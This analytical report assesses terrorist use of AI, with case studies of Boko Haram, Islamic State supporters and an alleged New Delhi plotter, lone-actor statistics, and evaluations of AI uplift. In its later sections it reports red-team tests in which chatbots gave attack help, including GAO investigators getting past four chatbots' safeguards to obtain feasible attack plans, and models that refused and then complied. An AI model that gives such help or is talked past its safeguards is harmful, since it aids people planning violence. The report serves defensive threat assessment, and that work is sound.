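The interviews provide much less information about how much the AI helped. One former fighter said that the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, then learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. The group might have reached that conclusion without AI after such losses. HSToday notes that the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS, however, quotes a passage in which several improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single one would have allowed. The passage seems to be about how improvements combine, so it is weak evidence that AI alone was decisive.

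The interview dates are also unclear. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. ASIS reports that most of the AI use in the study dates from 2024, and that AI companies say their safeguards have improved a lot since. The study can't show whether the same methods would work on current models, or what a trained unit could do with more capable ones.

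#### The Islamic State

In the Islamic State's wider network, supporters usually try a technology first and the organisation approves it later. Broekaert and Clarke first saw supporters using AI-generated images in about 2023. In August 2023 an unofficial pro-Islamic State outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the attack on Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. Other supporters argued about whether their religion allowed this, and later videos blurred the presenter's face.

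The first official guidance on using AI came from the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In June 2025 its magazine declared that using AI was a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. The magazine's articles on AI showed little technical understanding, and a detection tool classified one passage as entirely AI-generated. The articles did not discuss attacks, and the uses they recommended included coming up with ideas for a modest-fashion business.

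Supporters discussed attacks in chat rooms. Broekaert and Clarke saw people asking chatbots about explosives and proposing to use AI to write code for drones, but they mostly saw ideas rather than results. They could not tell whether anyone had shared working material in private. One user boasted that the code from a locally run model was "flawless", which shows enthusiasm but doesn't show that anyone had a working weapon.

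#### The New Delhi cell

In November 2025 an explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi killed several people. India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet in May 2026. According to CSIS, the charge sheet reportedly states that the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket-type device. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a similar finding by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, but that finding may rest on the same investigation.

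A court has not yet tested this allegation. Even if it is true, the explosion came from a car, so learning about rockets doesn't show that ChatGPT helped to make the bomb that went off. The allegation also mentions YouTube, so the cell might have learned as much without the chatbot.

| Group | Well supported | Alleged or uncertain | Talk and propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram | Both factions trained people to use AI and asked it for military advice | AI made bombs stronger and attacks better coordinated | Enthusiasm about AI and interest in mass-casualty weapons |
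| Islamic State network | Supporters made images, videos and translations | Supporters got working help with explosives or code | Magazine guidance, boasts in chat rooms |
| New Delhi cell | None so far | The main accused used ChatGPT to learn about a weapon | None reported |

### Gradual change or a sharp rise?

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It expects AI to make less skilled attackers only modestly more competent, because AI can organise information but can't supply nerve, trust, money or experience. Broekaert and Clarke mostly agree. They think AI only moderately increases the severity of the more likely uses, such as propaganda and planning, although it makes the worst cases worse. They also point out that small gains add up. Terrorists first used the internet for static websites, and now depend on it for much of their recruitment.

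Fishman, by contrast, thinks that the world is "on the cusp of a dramatic shift". He expects that within a few years small groups will use AI to strike chosen targets from a distance, probably with drones. His argument requires only that cheap, freely available models become good enough for people with low standards. He wrote most of the article in late 2024 and discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

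Juelich argues that analysts have significantly underestimated both how much terrorist groups already use AI and what they use it for.

Past forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated violent groups' use of new technology. Analysts were slow to take small drones seriously. A 2015 article discussed self-driving cars as bombs, but no group had used one by the time Broekaert and Clarke wrote in 2026. They add that earlier assessments of virtual reality paid too little attention to how the Islamic State actually adopts technology.

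The two sides are partly discussing different technologies. CSIS's reasons for caution apply strongly to weapons, since a bomb that fails may end a campaign, but much less to chatbots, since asking a question takes almost no money or effort and a group can ignore a bad answer if it recognises one. Groups can therefore adopt chatbots quickly while still adopting new weapons slowly, which is roughly what Juelich's interviews show. Boko Haram's factions organised themselves around a new tool within about two years and used it to improve familiar kinds of attack.

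News reports could exaggerate how much generative AI has changed the threat. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. But as more people use chatbots, more plotters will too, even if the number of plots stays the same. An assessor needs to know whether the number of plots, or of successful plots, has risen.

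Gradual change is the better default assumption for ordinary attacks by established groups, but it is less safe for weapons that groups have lacked the skill to make. Aum had the money and the will, so a tool that supplied the missing skill could have produced a sudden change after years of failure. Nobody has yet shown that AI does this for a violent group, but if it did, the historical pattern of slow adoption would give little warning.

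### Putting a delay and a share into a threat model

The cases give some idea of how long adoption takes.

| Technology and user | Starting point | Adoption | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, al-Qaeda and its associates | 2007, when analysts already expected it | 2010 | 3 years |
| Chatbots and image tools for propaganda, Islamic State supporters | Release of ChatGPT in late 2022 | 2023 | 1 year or less |
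| Chatbots for military advice, Boko Haram | Release of ChatGPT in late 2022 | Mostly 2024 | 1 to 2 years |
| Self-driving cars as bombs, any group | Discussion in 2015 | None by 2026 | Over 10 years |

The social media figure comes from Fishman's recollection of his time at a US military research centre. The starting points aren't strictly comparable. The last row is there because listing only successful adoptions would make groups look faster than they are.

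These delays also cover only the time from a technology's appearance to its use, not the further time before outsiders find out. Juelich's study appeared about two years after most of the use it describes. Broekaert and Clarke, writing only months earlier, had found few discussions of AI in operational planning among the Islamic State supporters they monitored. An assessment that relies on public evidence could therefore be two years out of date.

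A group that already has an AI unit, laptops and paid accounts may adopt a new model much faster than groups adopted the first chatbots, because it only has to switch. According to HSToday, these arrangements also make the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. For such groups, an assessor should probably set the delay for using a new model close to zero, but keep a longer delay for any unfamiliar weapon the model might help with.

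The other estimate is the share of groups that adopt a technology, which the assessor should weight by the harm each group does. Suppose there are a hundred groups, and the ten large ones cause 70% of the harm. If five large groups and five small ones adopt a tool, the adopters are 10% of the groups but account for about 37% of the harm, assuming harm is spread evenly among the large groups and among the small ones.

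The theories of adoption suggest dividing groups by whether they have money, territory, leaders interested in the technology, and links to others who use it, because groups with these should adopt sooner and more often. Kempkey and colleagues note that conflicts between states other than the great powers could enlarge the pool of radicalised people with operational experience, so the number of well-connected groups may grow.

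If adopters cause a share *a* of current expected harm, and the tool multiplies their success rate by *u* while everything else stays the same, then total expected harm is multiplied by

1 + *a*(*u* − 1)

In the example below, adoption starts after the delay and rises evenly to its final level over two years. The numbers are invented.

| Groups | Share of current harm | Delay | Final share adopting | Harm from adopters after 2 years | Harm from adopters after 5 years |
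|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With territory and outside links | 50% | 1 year | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Isolated | 50% | 3 years | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | | | 15% | 40% |

If the tool raises adopters' success rate by 50%, total expected harm is 7.5% higher after two years and 20% higher after five. An assessor who assumed that every group adopted at once would predict a 50% increase. If the connected groups already have AI units and adopt without delay, the two-year increase doubles to 15%. The delay is therefore worth some effort to estimate, especially for a developer deciding how long a safeguard has to last.

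The average share of groups that adopt a technology is the wrong measure for a catastrophic weapon, because a single group may be enough. Suppose five groups want such a weapon and each has a 10% chance of adopting a tool that makes it feasible. The expected share of adopters is only 10%, but the chance that at least one group adopts the tool is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This assumes that the groups decide independently. If they share trainers, as Boko Haram and the Islamic State have done, the chance that at least one adopts it may be lower, but the chance that several do is higher.

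## Modelling the lone attacker

Boko Haram's fighters could pass a question to a trained unit, but a lone actor has to think of the question, judge the chatbot's answer and act on it without help. AI could therefore matter more to lone actors than to organisations, because lone actors have more gaps to fill, or it could matter less, because they are less able to use what it tells them. Research from before chatbots helps to identify those gaps.

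### How often lone actors succeed

*Lone-Actor Terrorism*, by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, reviews 109 studies published between 2010 and 2020 and finds no agreed definition of a lone actor. Some researchers count only attackers who acted entirely alone, while others include pairs, trios or people with some outside support. The sociologist Ramón Spaaij, who uses a strict definition, attributed only 1.8% of terrorist incidents in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010 to lone actors.

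*Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) used a broader definition of a lone actor that included pairs and trios. Its database covers 120 people and 98 plots, 19 of them by pairs or trios, in 30 European countries from 2000 to 2014. About 73% of the plots led to an attack, 42% injured somebody and 24% killed somebody. Any of these figures could serve as the success rate in a threat model, so an assessor has to choose the one that matches the harm in question. All three are probably too high, because the public record often omits plots that people abandon or that the police stop early.

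The 98 plots in the dataset killed an average of two people each. Without Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, the average falls to 1.2. His attacks, counted as one entry, caused about 39% of the deaths, so a profile of the typical lone actor will miss much of the harm.

Most lone actors seem to have little technical skill. Thirty-nine of the 120 people used the internet to prepare, and 21 of those downloaded training manuals. Ten of the 21 later carried out bombings, but only Breivik's bomb killed anyone. Ellis and colleagues wonder whether the manuals were accurate. The instructions may also have been good enough, but the readers lacked the practice to follow them. A chatbot could correct bad instructions fairly easily. It could not replace practice, but unlike a manual, it could answer questions about what went wrong.

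Training also seems to help attackers avoid the police. The authorities prevented 18% of the attacks planned by people with military experience, compared with 36% of those planned by people without it.

Lone attacks in Europe may kill few people partly because weapons and training are hard for an individual to get, and not simply because the attacker acts alone. Kenyon and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan between 1997 and 2013 in which lone attacks were about as deadly as group attacks. One explanation is that weapons and training were easy to find there, even for one person.

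### Grievance, ideology and mental illness

Lone actors often combine a political or religious cause with personal frustrations and vendettas, according to Spaaij. Gill, in *Lone-actor terrorism*, concludes from a survey of the field that their motivation is not purely ideological. But in one study that Kenyon and colleagues cite, ideology played a prominent part in the decision to use violence for most of the 35 American lone actors examined.

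Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, analysed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and concluded that the boundaries between ideologies are increasingly blurred. An assessor who has to choose one row of an intent table for an attacker who draws on several ideologies may choose the wrong one.

A personal grievance changes the attacker's decision in two ways. It can tie the attack to a particular person or place, so that help with a much larger attack is worth little to the attacker. It can also make the decision unstable, since a divorce or a lost job may within days raise the value the attacker places on the attempt itself. Kenyon and colleagues report that in 14.5% of 62 vehicle attacks in Israel and the West Bank, the attacker had a personal problem, such as a family conflict, shortly beforehand.

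About 40% of lone actors in American and European studies had some form of mental illness. In a comparison of 119 lone actors and 448 members of terrorist groups, past mental illness was 13.5 times as likely among the lone actors, according to *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence*. Part of this gap comes from group members' low rates of mental disorder, which were below those of the general population in a later study by some of the same researchers. Groups may turn away recruits who seem unstable. Reporting may also add to the gap. Ellis and Pantucci (2016) suggest in *Lone-Actor Terrorism* that people ask about mental health more often when an attacker was alone.

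Kenyon and colleagues found that many lone actors with a mental illness prepared their attacks in an organised way, so an assessor shouldn't take a diagnosis as a sign that someone can't plan.

These traits are also useless for picking attackers out of a population. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone actors with a sample of 2,108 ordinary people and found that the lone actors were more likely to have a diagnosed mental disorder, a criminal conviction or military experience. Suppose 40% of lone actors and 10% of adults have some trait. In a country with 50 million adults and ten lone actors, the trait would fit four lone actors and five million other people.

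### Contact with others and time to plan

Few lone actors are isolated. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues studied 55 of them in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*. According to Kenyon and colleagues' summary, 62% had earlier contact with radical circles and 78% received encouragement from other people. In the European database, 67% had never been active in an extremist group. These findings are compatible because a person can be in contact with extremists without joining a group. Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2018) argue that the idea of the "lone wolf" needs overhauling.

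Lone actors also tend to avoid arrest for longer than members of groups. Brent Smith and colleagues studied 264 incidents in the United States and found that the time between the first preparatory act and arrest was significantly longer for lone actors. This period includes any time between an attack and the attacker's capture, so it does not measure how long one attack takes to plan. A serial bomber like Kaczynski can stay free for 17 years, and such cases raise the average. If nine attackers are each arrested after one year and a tenth after 17, the average is 2.6 years, although the typical attacker was arrested after one. Groups are also easier to infiltrate, which would lead to earlier arrests even if they planned no faster.

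Planning times vary widely. In a sample of 35 American lone actors, 63% planned at length. Breivik claimed to have thought about his attacks for almost a decade and spent at least a year on direct planning. Gill concludes that lone attacks are rarely sudden but that this may be changing. Zhang cites an American dataset in which some plots took only days, though it isn't limited to lone actors.

How long an attacker plans affects which AI model an assessor should consider. Someone who prepares for two years may start with one model and finish with a much better one, so a test of the first model will understate the help they received. Someone who acts within a week has little time to learn anything from a chatbot.

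### Why estimates of leakage differ

Leakage occurs when an attacker reveals their intentions to other people before the attack. Many researchers also count signs of extreme views as leakage, which is one reason their estimates of the share of attackers who leak range from about a fifth to more than three quarters.

Ellis and colleagues found leakage by 46% of their 120 lone actors. It showed only extreme views in 35% of cases, indicated an intention to act in 44%, and included details of the plan in 21%. These percentages add up to 100, although fewer than half of the people leaked anything, so they must be shares of those who leaked. The fifth who gave away details were therefore about 10% of all the lone actors (21% of 46%).

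Other studies give much higher figures. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) summarises a 2014 study by Gill and colleagues of what other people knew about 119 lone actors. Hamm and Spaaij measured leakage in the United States.

| Study | Extreme views or any other sign | Intention to act | Details of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
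| Ellis and colleagues, Europe | 46% | About 30% | About 10% |
| Gill and colleagues, 2014 | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | 86% | 58% | Not given |
| Hamm and Spaaij, US after 2001 | 76% | Not given | Not given |

Definitions explain why the rates fall from left to right within a row, but not the difference between 10% and 58% in the last column. Missing information probably explains some of that difference. Suppose that in 100 cases, 40 people leaked, 10 did not, and 50 left no evidence either way. The leakage rate is 40% if the unknown cases are counted as not leaking and 80% if they are left out. Ellis and colleagues worked from public sources and had many unknown entries.

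Police methods may raise the American figures for leakage. Rose and Morrison studied court records for 31 ISIS-inspired people in the United States. These people tended to express general support online and in public, but to reveal intentions and plans in conversation with people they took for fellow sympathisers. Some of these supposed sympathisers may have been undercover FBI agents, in which case the police operation produced the leakage. Everyone in the sample had been convicted, so the sample leaves out anyone who told nobody and died in the attack.

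For a threat model, the share of attackers who leak details of their plan is more useful than the share who give any sign of it, and 10% to 58% is a reasonable range for the former. Leakage leads to detection only if somebody recognises it and reports it. It was also becoming less common before chatbots. Gill and colleagues found less of it among attackers from 2006 to 2013 than among those from 1990 to 2005. Chatbots could reduce it further if plotters ask a chatbot questions they would otherwise have asked a friend, although those conversations can also leave a record.

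### Lone actors and unconventional weapons

Lone actors have pursued CBRN weapons less often than organisations have, and on a smaller scale. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* describes an analysis, led by Lauren Pinson, of 458 CBRN events between 1990 and 2011. Lone actors and small independent cells were behind 14% of them, or about 64. Pinson said that these attackers hardly behave like "the super-empowered individual of our nightmares". Of the events they were behind, 51% ended in an attack, compared with 42% for formal organisations.

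As with biological weapons alone, the higher figure for lone actors probably reflects cruder plots rather than greater skill. Ackerman and Pinson (2014), in *An Army of One*, found that lone actors largely fitted their ambitions to their abilities. Someone who plans only what they can already do will usually get as far as attempting it. The figures also include attacks that hurt no one.

Spaaij instead attributes the low death tolls of lone attackers to a gap between what they intend and what they can do. The two explanations lead to different forecasts about AI misuse. If lone attackers already want to do more than they can, an AI model that improves their abilities should mainly raise their success rate. If they choose modest plans because their abilities are modest, the same model may also lead them to choose more ambitious plans, which would make attacks more severe.

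A more ambitious plan doesn't always increase the expected harm. Suppose an attacker has a simple plan that would kill five people and has a 24% chance of success, for an expected toll of 1.2 deaths. A chatbot persuades the attacker to switch to a plan that would kill 30 people but has only a 2% chance of success, which lowers the expected toll to 0.6. If a later model raises that chance to 10%, the expected toll rises to 3. An assessor who saw AI lead several lone actors into failed plans might conclude that it was making them less dangerous, and wrongly expect the same of the next model.

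Lone actors also want such weapons for different reasons than organisations do. Ackerman and Pinson found that they care less about collective religious or ethnic causes and more about narrow or personal ones. In START's figures, religious organisations were behind 56% of events involving formal groups, while religious ideology accounted for only 14% to 18% of lone-actor attacks. An assessor therefore shouldn't copy the intent rating of a religious organisation into the profile of a person who merely admires it.

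### What an organisation has and a lone actor lacks

A lone actor usually has less money, less expertise and less ability to watch a target than an organisation, and fewer people to share the work or notice mistakes. A chatbot could make up for some of these disadvantages.

| What an organisation provides | Could a chatbot supply it? |
|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge | Largely, although a novice may not notice errors |
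| Practical skill | In part; it can discuss a failure but can't give the person practice |
| Help with planning | In part; it can organise public information and suggest an order of work |
| Encouragement | Probably, since it is always available and may agree too readily |
| Criticism from comrades | Uncertain; a flattering model may approve a bad plan |
| Money, materials and workspace | Very little |
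| More people | For work on a computer, increasingly; for physical work, no |

The last row suggests that AI will help lone actors most with cyberattacks. A model that can break into computers without guidance does the work of several skilled people, and the attacker needs no workshop. A physical attack still requires someone to get and handle materials and to be there in person.

Capability tests don't measure whether a chatbot encourages an attacker or exaggerates their chances of success, so encouragement is easy to overlook. Other people encouraged most of the lone actors in Schuurman and colleagues' sample, and a chatbot could take over that role. ICCT cites researchers who argue that chatbots' design tends to reinforce radicalisation. An organisation can also hold people back, for instance by telling an impatient recruit to wait, and someone who relies on a chatbot may get the encouragement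 without that restraint.

The risk of a biological attack depends partly on how many barriers a model helps the attacker overcome. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three technical barriers for lone actors or very small groups who want to start an epidemic: finding a suitable virus, acquiring laboratory skills, and planning the operation without being stopped. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of getting past each of two barriers, and so a 1% chance of getting past both. A model that raises one of these chances to 50% increases the overall chance to 5%, while a model that raises both to 50% increases it to 25%. A developer who tests only one kind of help and assumes that the other barrier will hold could badly underestimate the combined effect.

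### Plots that involved AI

ICCT's October 2026 study examines violent plots in Europe and North America in which chatbots may have helped with preparation, and excludes the use of AI for propaganda. It analyses twelve plots and refers to "at least eleven" since the beginning of 2025. The figures are consistent because the second is a minimum, which makes it the safer one to use for that period.

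ICCT opens with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026. Police suspected the teenager of planning a school attack for ideological reasons and alleged that AI had played a part. The case is evidence that investigators now look for AI use. Many details remain secret, so it doesn't yet show what the teenager asked or whether the answers helped.

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, describe a separate database of plots and attacks from that year. They found three main uses of AI:

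- learning, on subjects from avoiding detection to explosives
- visualising, for example by creating images of the planned attack
- refining tactics through a personalised conversation

Only the first and third could directly make an attacker more capable. An image of a planned attack may still affect the attempt rate if it makes the attack feel more real or glorious to the person planning it.

Broekaert and Webber report a notable rise in such cases. Their count can't be added to ICCT's because the periods overlap and the same plot may appear in both. ICCT also limits its analysis to two regions and to plots that chatbots supported, while Broekaert and Webber cover AI tools more generally. Neither count is limited to lone actors, so an assessor who wants a lone-actor rate has to sort the cases first.

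### What case files cannot show

A case file may record that a plotter asked a chatbot for help, but not what would have happened otherwise. The plotter might have found the same answer with a search engine, asked a friend or given up. Counting such cases can therefore mislead. Nearly all of the plots by European attackers who downloaded manuals killed nobody, but an analyst who counted them at the time could easily have concluded that the internet had made lone actors much deadlier, because it featured in so many plots.

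There are also too few cases to reveal a moderate effect. Suppose 24% of plots normally kill somebody, as in the European database, and AI raises this to 36%. Among twelve plots, we would then expect about four to be deadly instead of about three. Even at the higher rate, there is roughly a one in three chance that three or fewer would be deadly. AI could therefore make each plot 50% more likely to kill, and the results of twelve plots could still look much like those of the past.

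Successful users may be missing from the files. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with a developer, and may destroy the computer before the attack. Other users may be missing because they have not attacked yet.

The opposite problem arises when AI use exposes a plot. Imagine 100 plotters, half of whom consult a chatbot. The police catch 20% of those who don't and, because the conversations reveal their plans, 40% of those who do. They foil 30 plots, 20 of which involve AI. Someone who read only the files of foiled plots would conclude that two thirds of plotters use AI, when the true share is half. They might also conclude that AI makes plots fail, since its users get caught twice as often. That would be true of these plotters, but it wouldn't show how good the help was, and it would stop being true once they moved to models that keep no records.

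Every case file on an attacker is compiled with hindsight. In *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026) applied an 18-item checklist of warning signs to the man who carried out the deadliest attack on Jews in American history, and found 72% of them. They knew whom to study and could use evidence that emerged after the attack. Investigators assessing someone who has not carried out an attack have less evidence, and most people who show some of the signs will never attack anyone.

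Confidential records can fill some of the gaps. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* used them to study lone actors in Britain and found that the vast majority showed a grievance, a growing intent to act, increasing capability and signs of planning. This broadly agrees with research based on news reports, so the general picture isn't just a result of what journalists choose to cover. However, we can't learn from even a complete police file what the same person would have done without a chatbot.

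### A completed lone-actor profile

The profile below describes one person in Europe planning a conventional attack. It adds motive and outcomes to the capacities in Zhang's form.

The average of 1.2 deaths per plot, which excludes Breivik, includes plots that failed, so a model that multiplied it by the 24% success rate would count the failures twice. Among plots that killed anyone, the average was about five deaths.

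| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | One; pairs get a separate profile | Studies that mix them are hard to interpret |
| Aim | Revenge on people whom the attacker blames for a political and a personal grievance | Mixed motives are common |
| Cost accepted | Prison or death | Assumption; also test an attacker who hopes to escape |
| Skill | Uses ordinary chatbots; no specialist training | Most lone attacks are crude |
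| Money and equipment | Under $1,000; publicly available items | Assumption, in line with the Timms stabbing |
| Planning time | Six months; also test one week and two years | Wide variation between cases |
| Contacts | Talks to sympathisers but has no accomplice | Most had radical contacts; few were isolated |
| Chance of leaking details | 10% to 58% | European database and Gill and colleagues |
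| Success rate without AI | 24%, where success means killing somebody | European database; probably too high |
| Severity | Five deaths per successful attack | European database without Breivik |
| Likely help from AI | Explanations, planning and encouragement | Judgement; case files don't show the size of the effect |

A profile describes one person, so it does not give the attempt rate for a population. To get that rate, the assessor has to estimate how many people fit the profile and how often they attempt an attack.

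A second profile should cover the rare person who has specialist skill or prepares for years. In the European data, a 50% rise in the success rate of everyone except Breivik would have added about 59 deaths over 15 years, while one more attacker as deadly as Breivik would have added about 76. An assessor should therefore ask both how many people a model could move from the first profile to the second and how much it helps those who stay in the first.

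## Measuring how much an AI model helps an ideological attacker

Case files can't isolate the effect of AI, so researchers also measure it directly. Some send models the questions an attacker might ask and grade the answers. This is quick and can cover any kind of attack, but it doesn't test whether a person could use the answers. Other researchers run trials in which one group of people gets an AI model and another gets only the internet, then compare what the groups achieve. These trials do test people, but the participants are volunteers who, unlike attackers, don't want to hurt anyone.

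### Asking models to help with terrorism

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, published a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI. *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives the results, and *Guardrails Under Test* explains the design. The organisation listed about 150 ways of misusing AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. Every prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second try after a refusal. The testers worded each request three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, no particular purpose, and an innocent purpose.

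Of nearly 2,500 graded responses, 57% were outright refusals. Another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave usable uplift over ordinary public sources. Since 43% were not full refusals, roughly one in ten must have complied to some degree without giving an attacker anything new. A refusal rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a model helps.

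The total includes two open-weight models that had been modified to remove their ability to refuse. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, and every compliant answer from these two was useful, about 28% of the answers from the other 25 models would be useful.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, at about 92 responses per model, or little more than one prompt for each type of misuse in each wording. That is too few to rank models of similar quality but enough to show broad patterns. For example, the models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons or getting firearms.

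When the testers changed the stated purpose from harm to research and left the technical content alone, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. This is the benchmark's closest test of the attacker's motive, although it varies only what attackers say about themselves. A model that relies on stated intent may stop an angry teenager who announces a plan, but it is less likely to stop a trained unit like Boko Haram's, whose members would presumably learn not to reveal their plans.

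#### A third of responses, or three in five models?

Tech Against Terrorism later extended the test to more than 130 models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five failed. A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100.

The earlier figure was a share of responses, so this doesn't mean that models became twice as dangerous between July and October. If a model gives a complete answer to an average of only one mass-casualty request in 200, there is a 63% chance that it will give at least one, and therefore fail, over 200 such requests, so most models could fail while refusing almost every request.

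The more useful measure depends on how persistent the attacker is. An attacker who will keep asking for weeks may need only one useful response, so the strict rule is appropriate. The share of useful responses is a better guide for an attacker who gives up after two tries.

News reports also differ on what the later figure covers. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), which retells the CBS story in Turkish, applies "three in five" to models without their safeguards, not to all the models tested. It also reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after modification. A high score for an open-weight model is therefore little reassurance if the attacker can get a modified copy. But modification can also make a model less competent, so testers should check both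 whether it answers and how accurate its answers are.

#### Twelve hours with a chatbot

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested far fewer models but tested each one much more intensively. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The chatbots' safeguards responded every time, for example by refusing, removing content or suspending accounts. The investigators got around them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews.

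ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO assigned the chatbots to the two scenarios at random, ran each test once and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. All four attempts succeeded, which is worrying, but the sample is small. If each attempt had only a 50% chance of success, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen.

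Unlike most attackers, the investigators could also ask a bomb squad commander whether a plan was sound. They had no reason to fear a suspended account, which a plotter might take as a sign that the police are coming. GAO's result is therefore most relevant to a persistent attacker who doesn't scare easily.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have improved their safeguards since the spring. Models and safeguards change quickly, so the result may already be out of date, but only repeating the test would show whether the improvements stop someone who spends 12 hours trying.

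#### Tests with a character or a conversation

Testers can also give the imaginary attacker a personality. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) describes an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which testers posed as teenagers planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots gave actionable help, though this is again a count of chatbots, not answers.

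The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a benchmark that simulates whole conversations in which a user glorifies terrorist attacks or justifies violence as a response to a grievance (Digital Public Square, *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*). Because encouragement usually builds up over a conversation, the benchmark may also capture it.

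### Was the information already public?

Critics of tests of answers usually object that an attacker could have found the same information with a search engine. GAO accepts that the information in its plans wasn't new, but says that the chatbots assembled it in hours, not weeks or months. This is plausible, but all four of GAO's runs used AI, so GAO did not measure how long the work would have taken without AI.

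Tech Against Terrorism compared the models' answers with what a competent person would find on the web in a comparable time, using equivalent automated searches, and graded the difference. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond the public material, and nine gave accurate content that an attacker could act on. This is reasonable evidence against the objection, although a model needed only one answer that went beyond the public material to be counted among the fifteen.

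In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic-risk non-profit, similarly sees a stark difference between getting everything in one answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

The strength of the objection depends on the attacker's patience. An attacker who will act this week gains whatever would have taken more than a week to find by searching, but AI mainly saves time for one who will spend two years, because that person could have found much of it anyway. A benchmark that allows only a few minutes of searching will therefore overstate uplift for the patient attacker.

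But the objection does not cover every way a chatbot can help. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that small contributions add up for people who are radicalising themselves. A chatbot might correct a misunderstanding, overcome a hesitation or make someone feel their project is taken seriously. None of this requires secret information. The argument is persuasive, but the benchmark's single questions can't test it.

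### Trials with volunteers

Researchers need a control group to find out what people can do with the answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report in full the trial in which AI made novices about four times as accurate. (The first author is not the Zhang who designed the attacker taxonomy.) The 57 participants worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. The AI group could use several leading models from mid-2025.

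Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of between three and four. The headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is an odds ratio. On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. The novices could have done better still, since the best model working alone scored 49% on one molecular biology test, while novices with AI scored 25%.

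AI did not help on one long task, where the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. The researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper, and they suggest this removed AI's advantage. If they are right, much of the benefit on such tasks may come from finding the right source. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

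In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do hands-on laboratory work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The three core tasks represented the main steps of producing a virus, and the simplest was growing cells.

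| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The result for the core tasks is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished them that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

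Before the trial, Hong and colleagues asked biology experts and skilled forecasters to predict the results. The forecasts of 27% completion with AI and 12% without were both far too high, which is a reason to be wary of threat models that rely on expert guesses about novices.

### Why the two trials disagree

The trials measured different kinds of success. A model may be able to give the correct answer to a written question, and a novice can copy it. Laboratory work also requires practical skill, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Completing the core sequence also required finishing all three tasks, so a participant who finished two counted as a failure.

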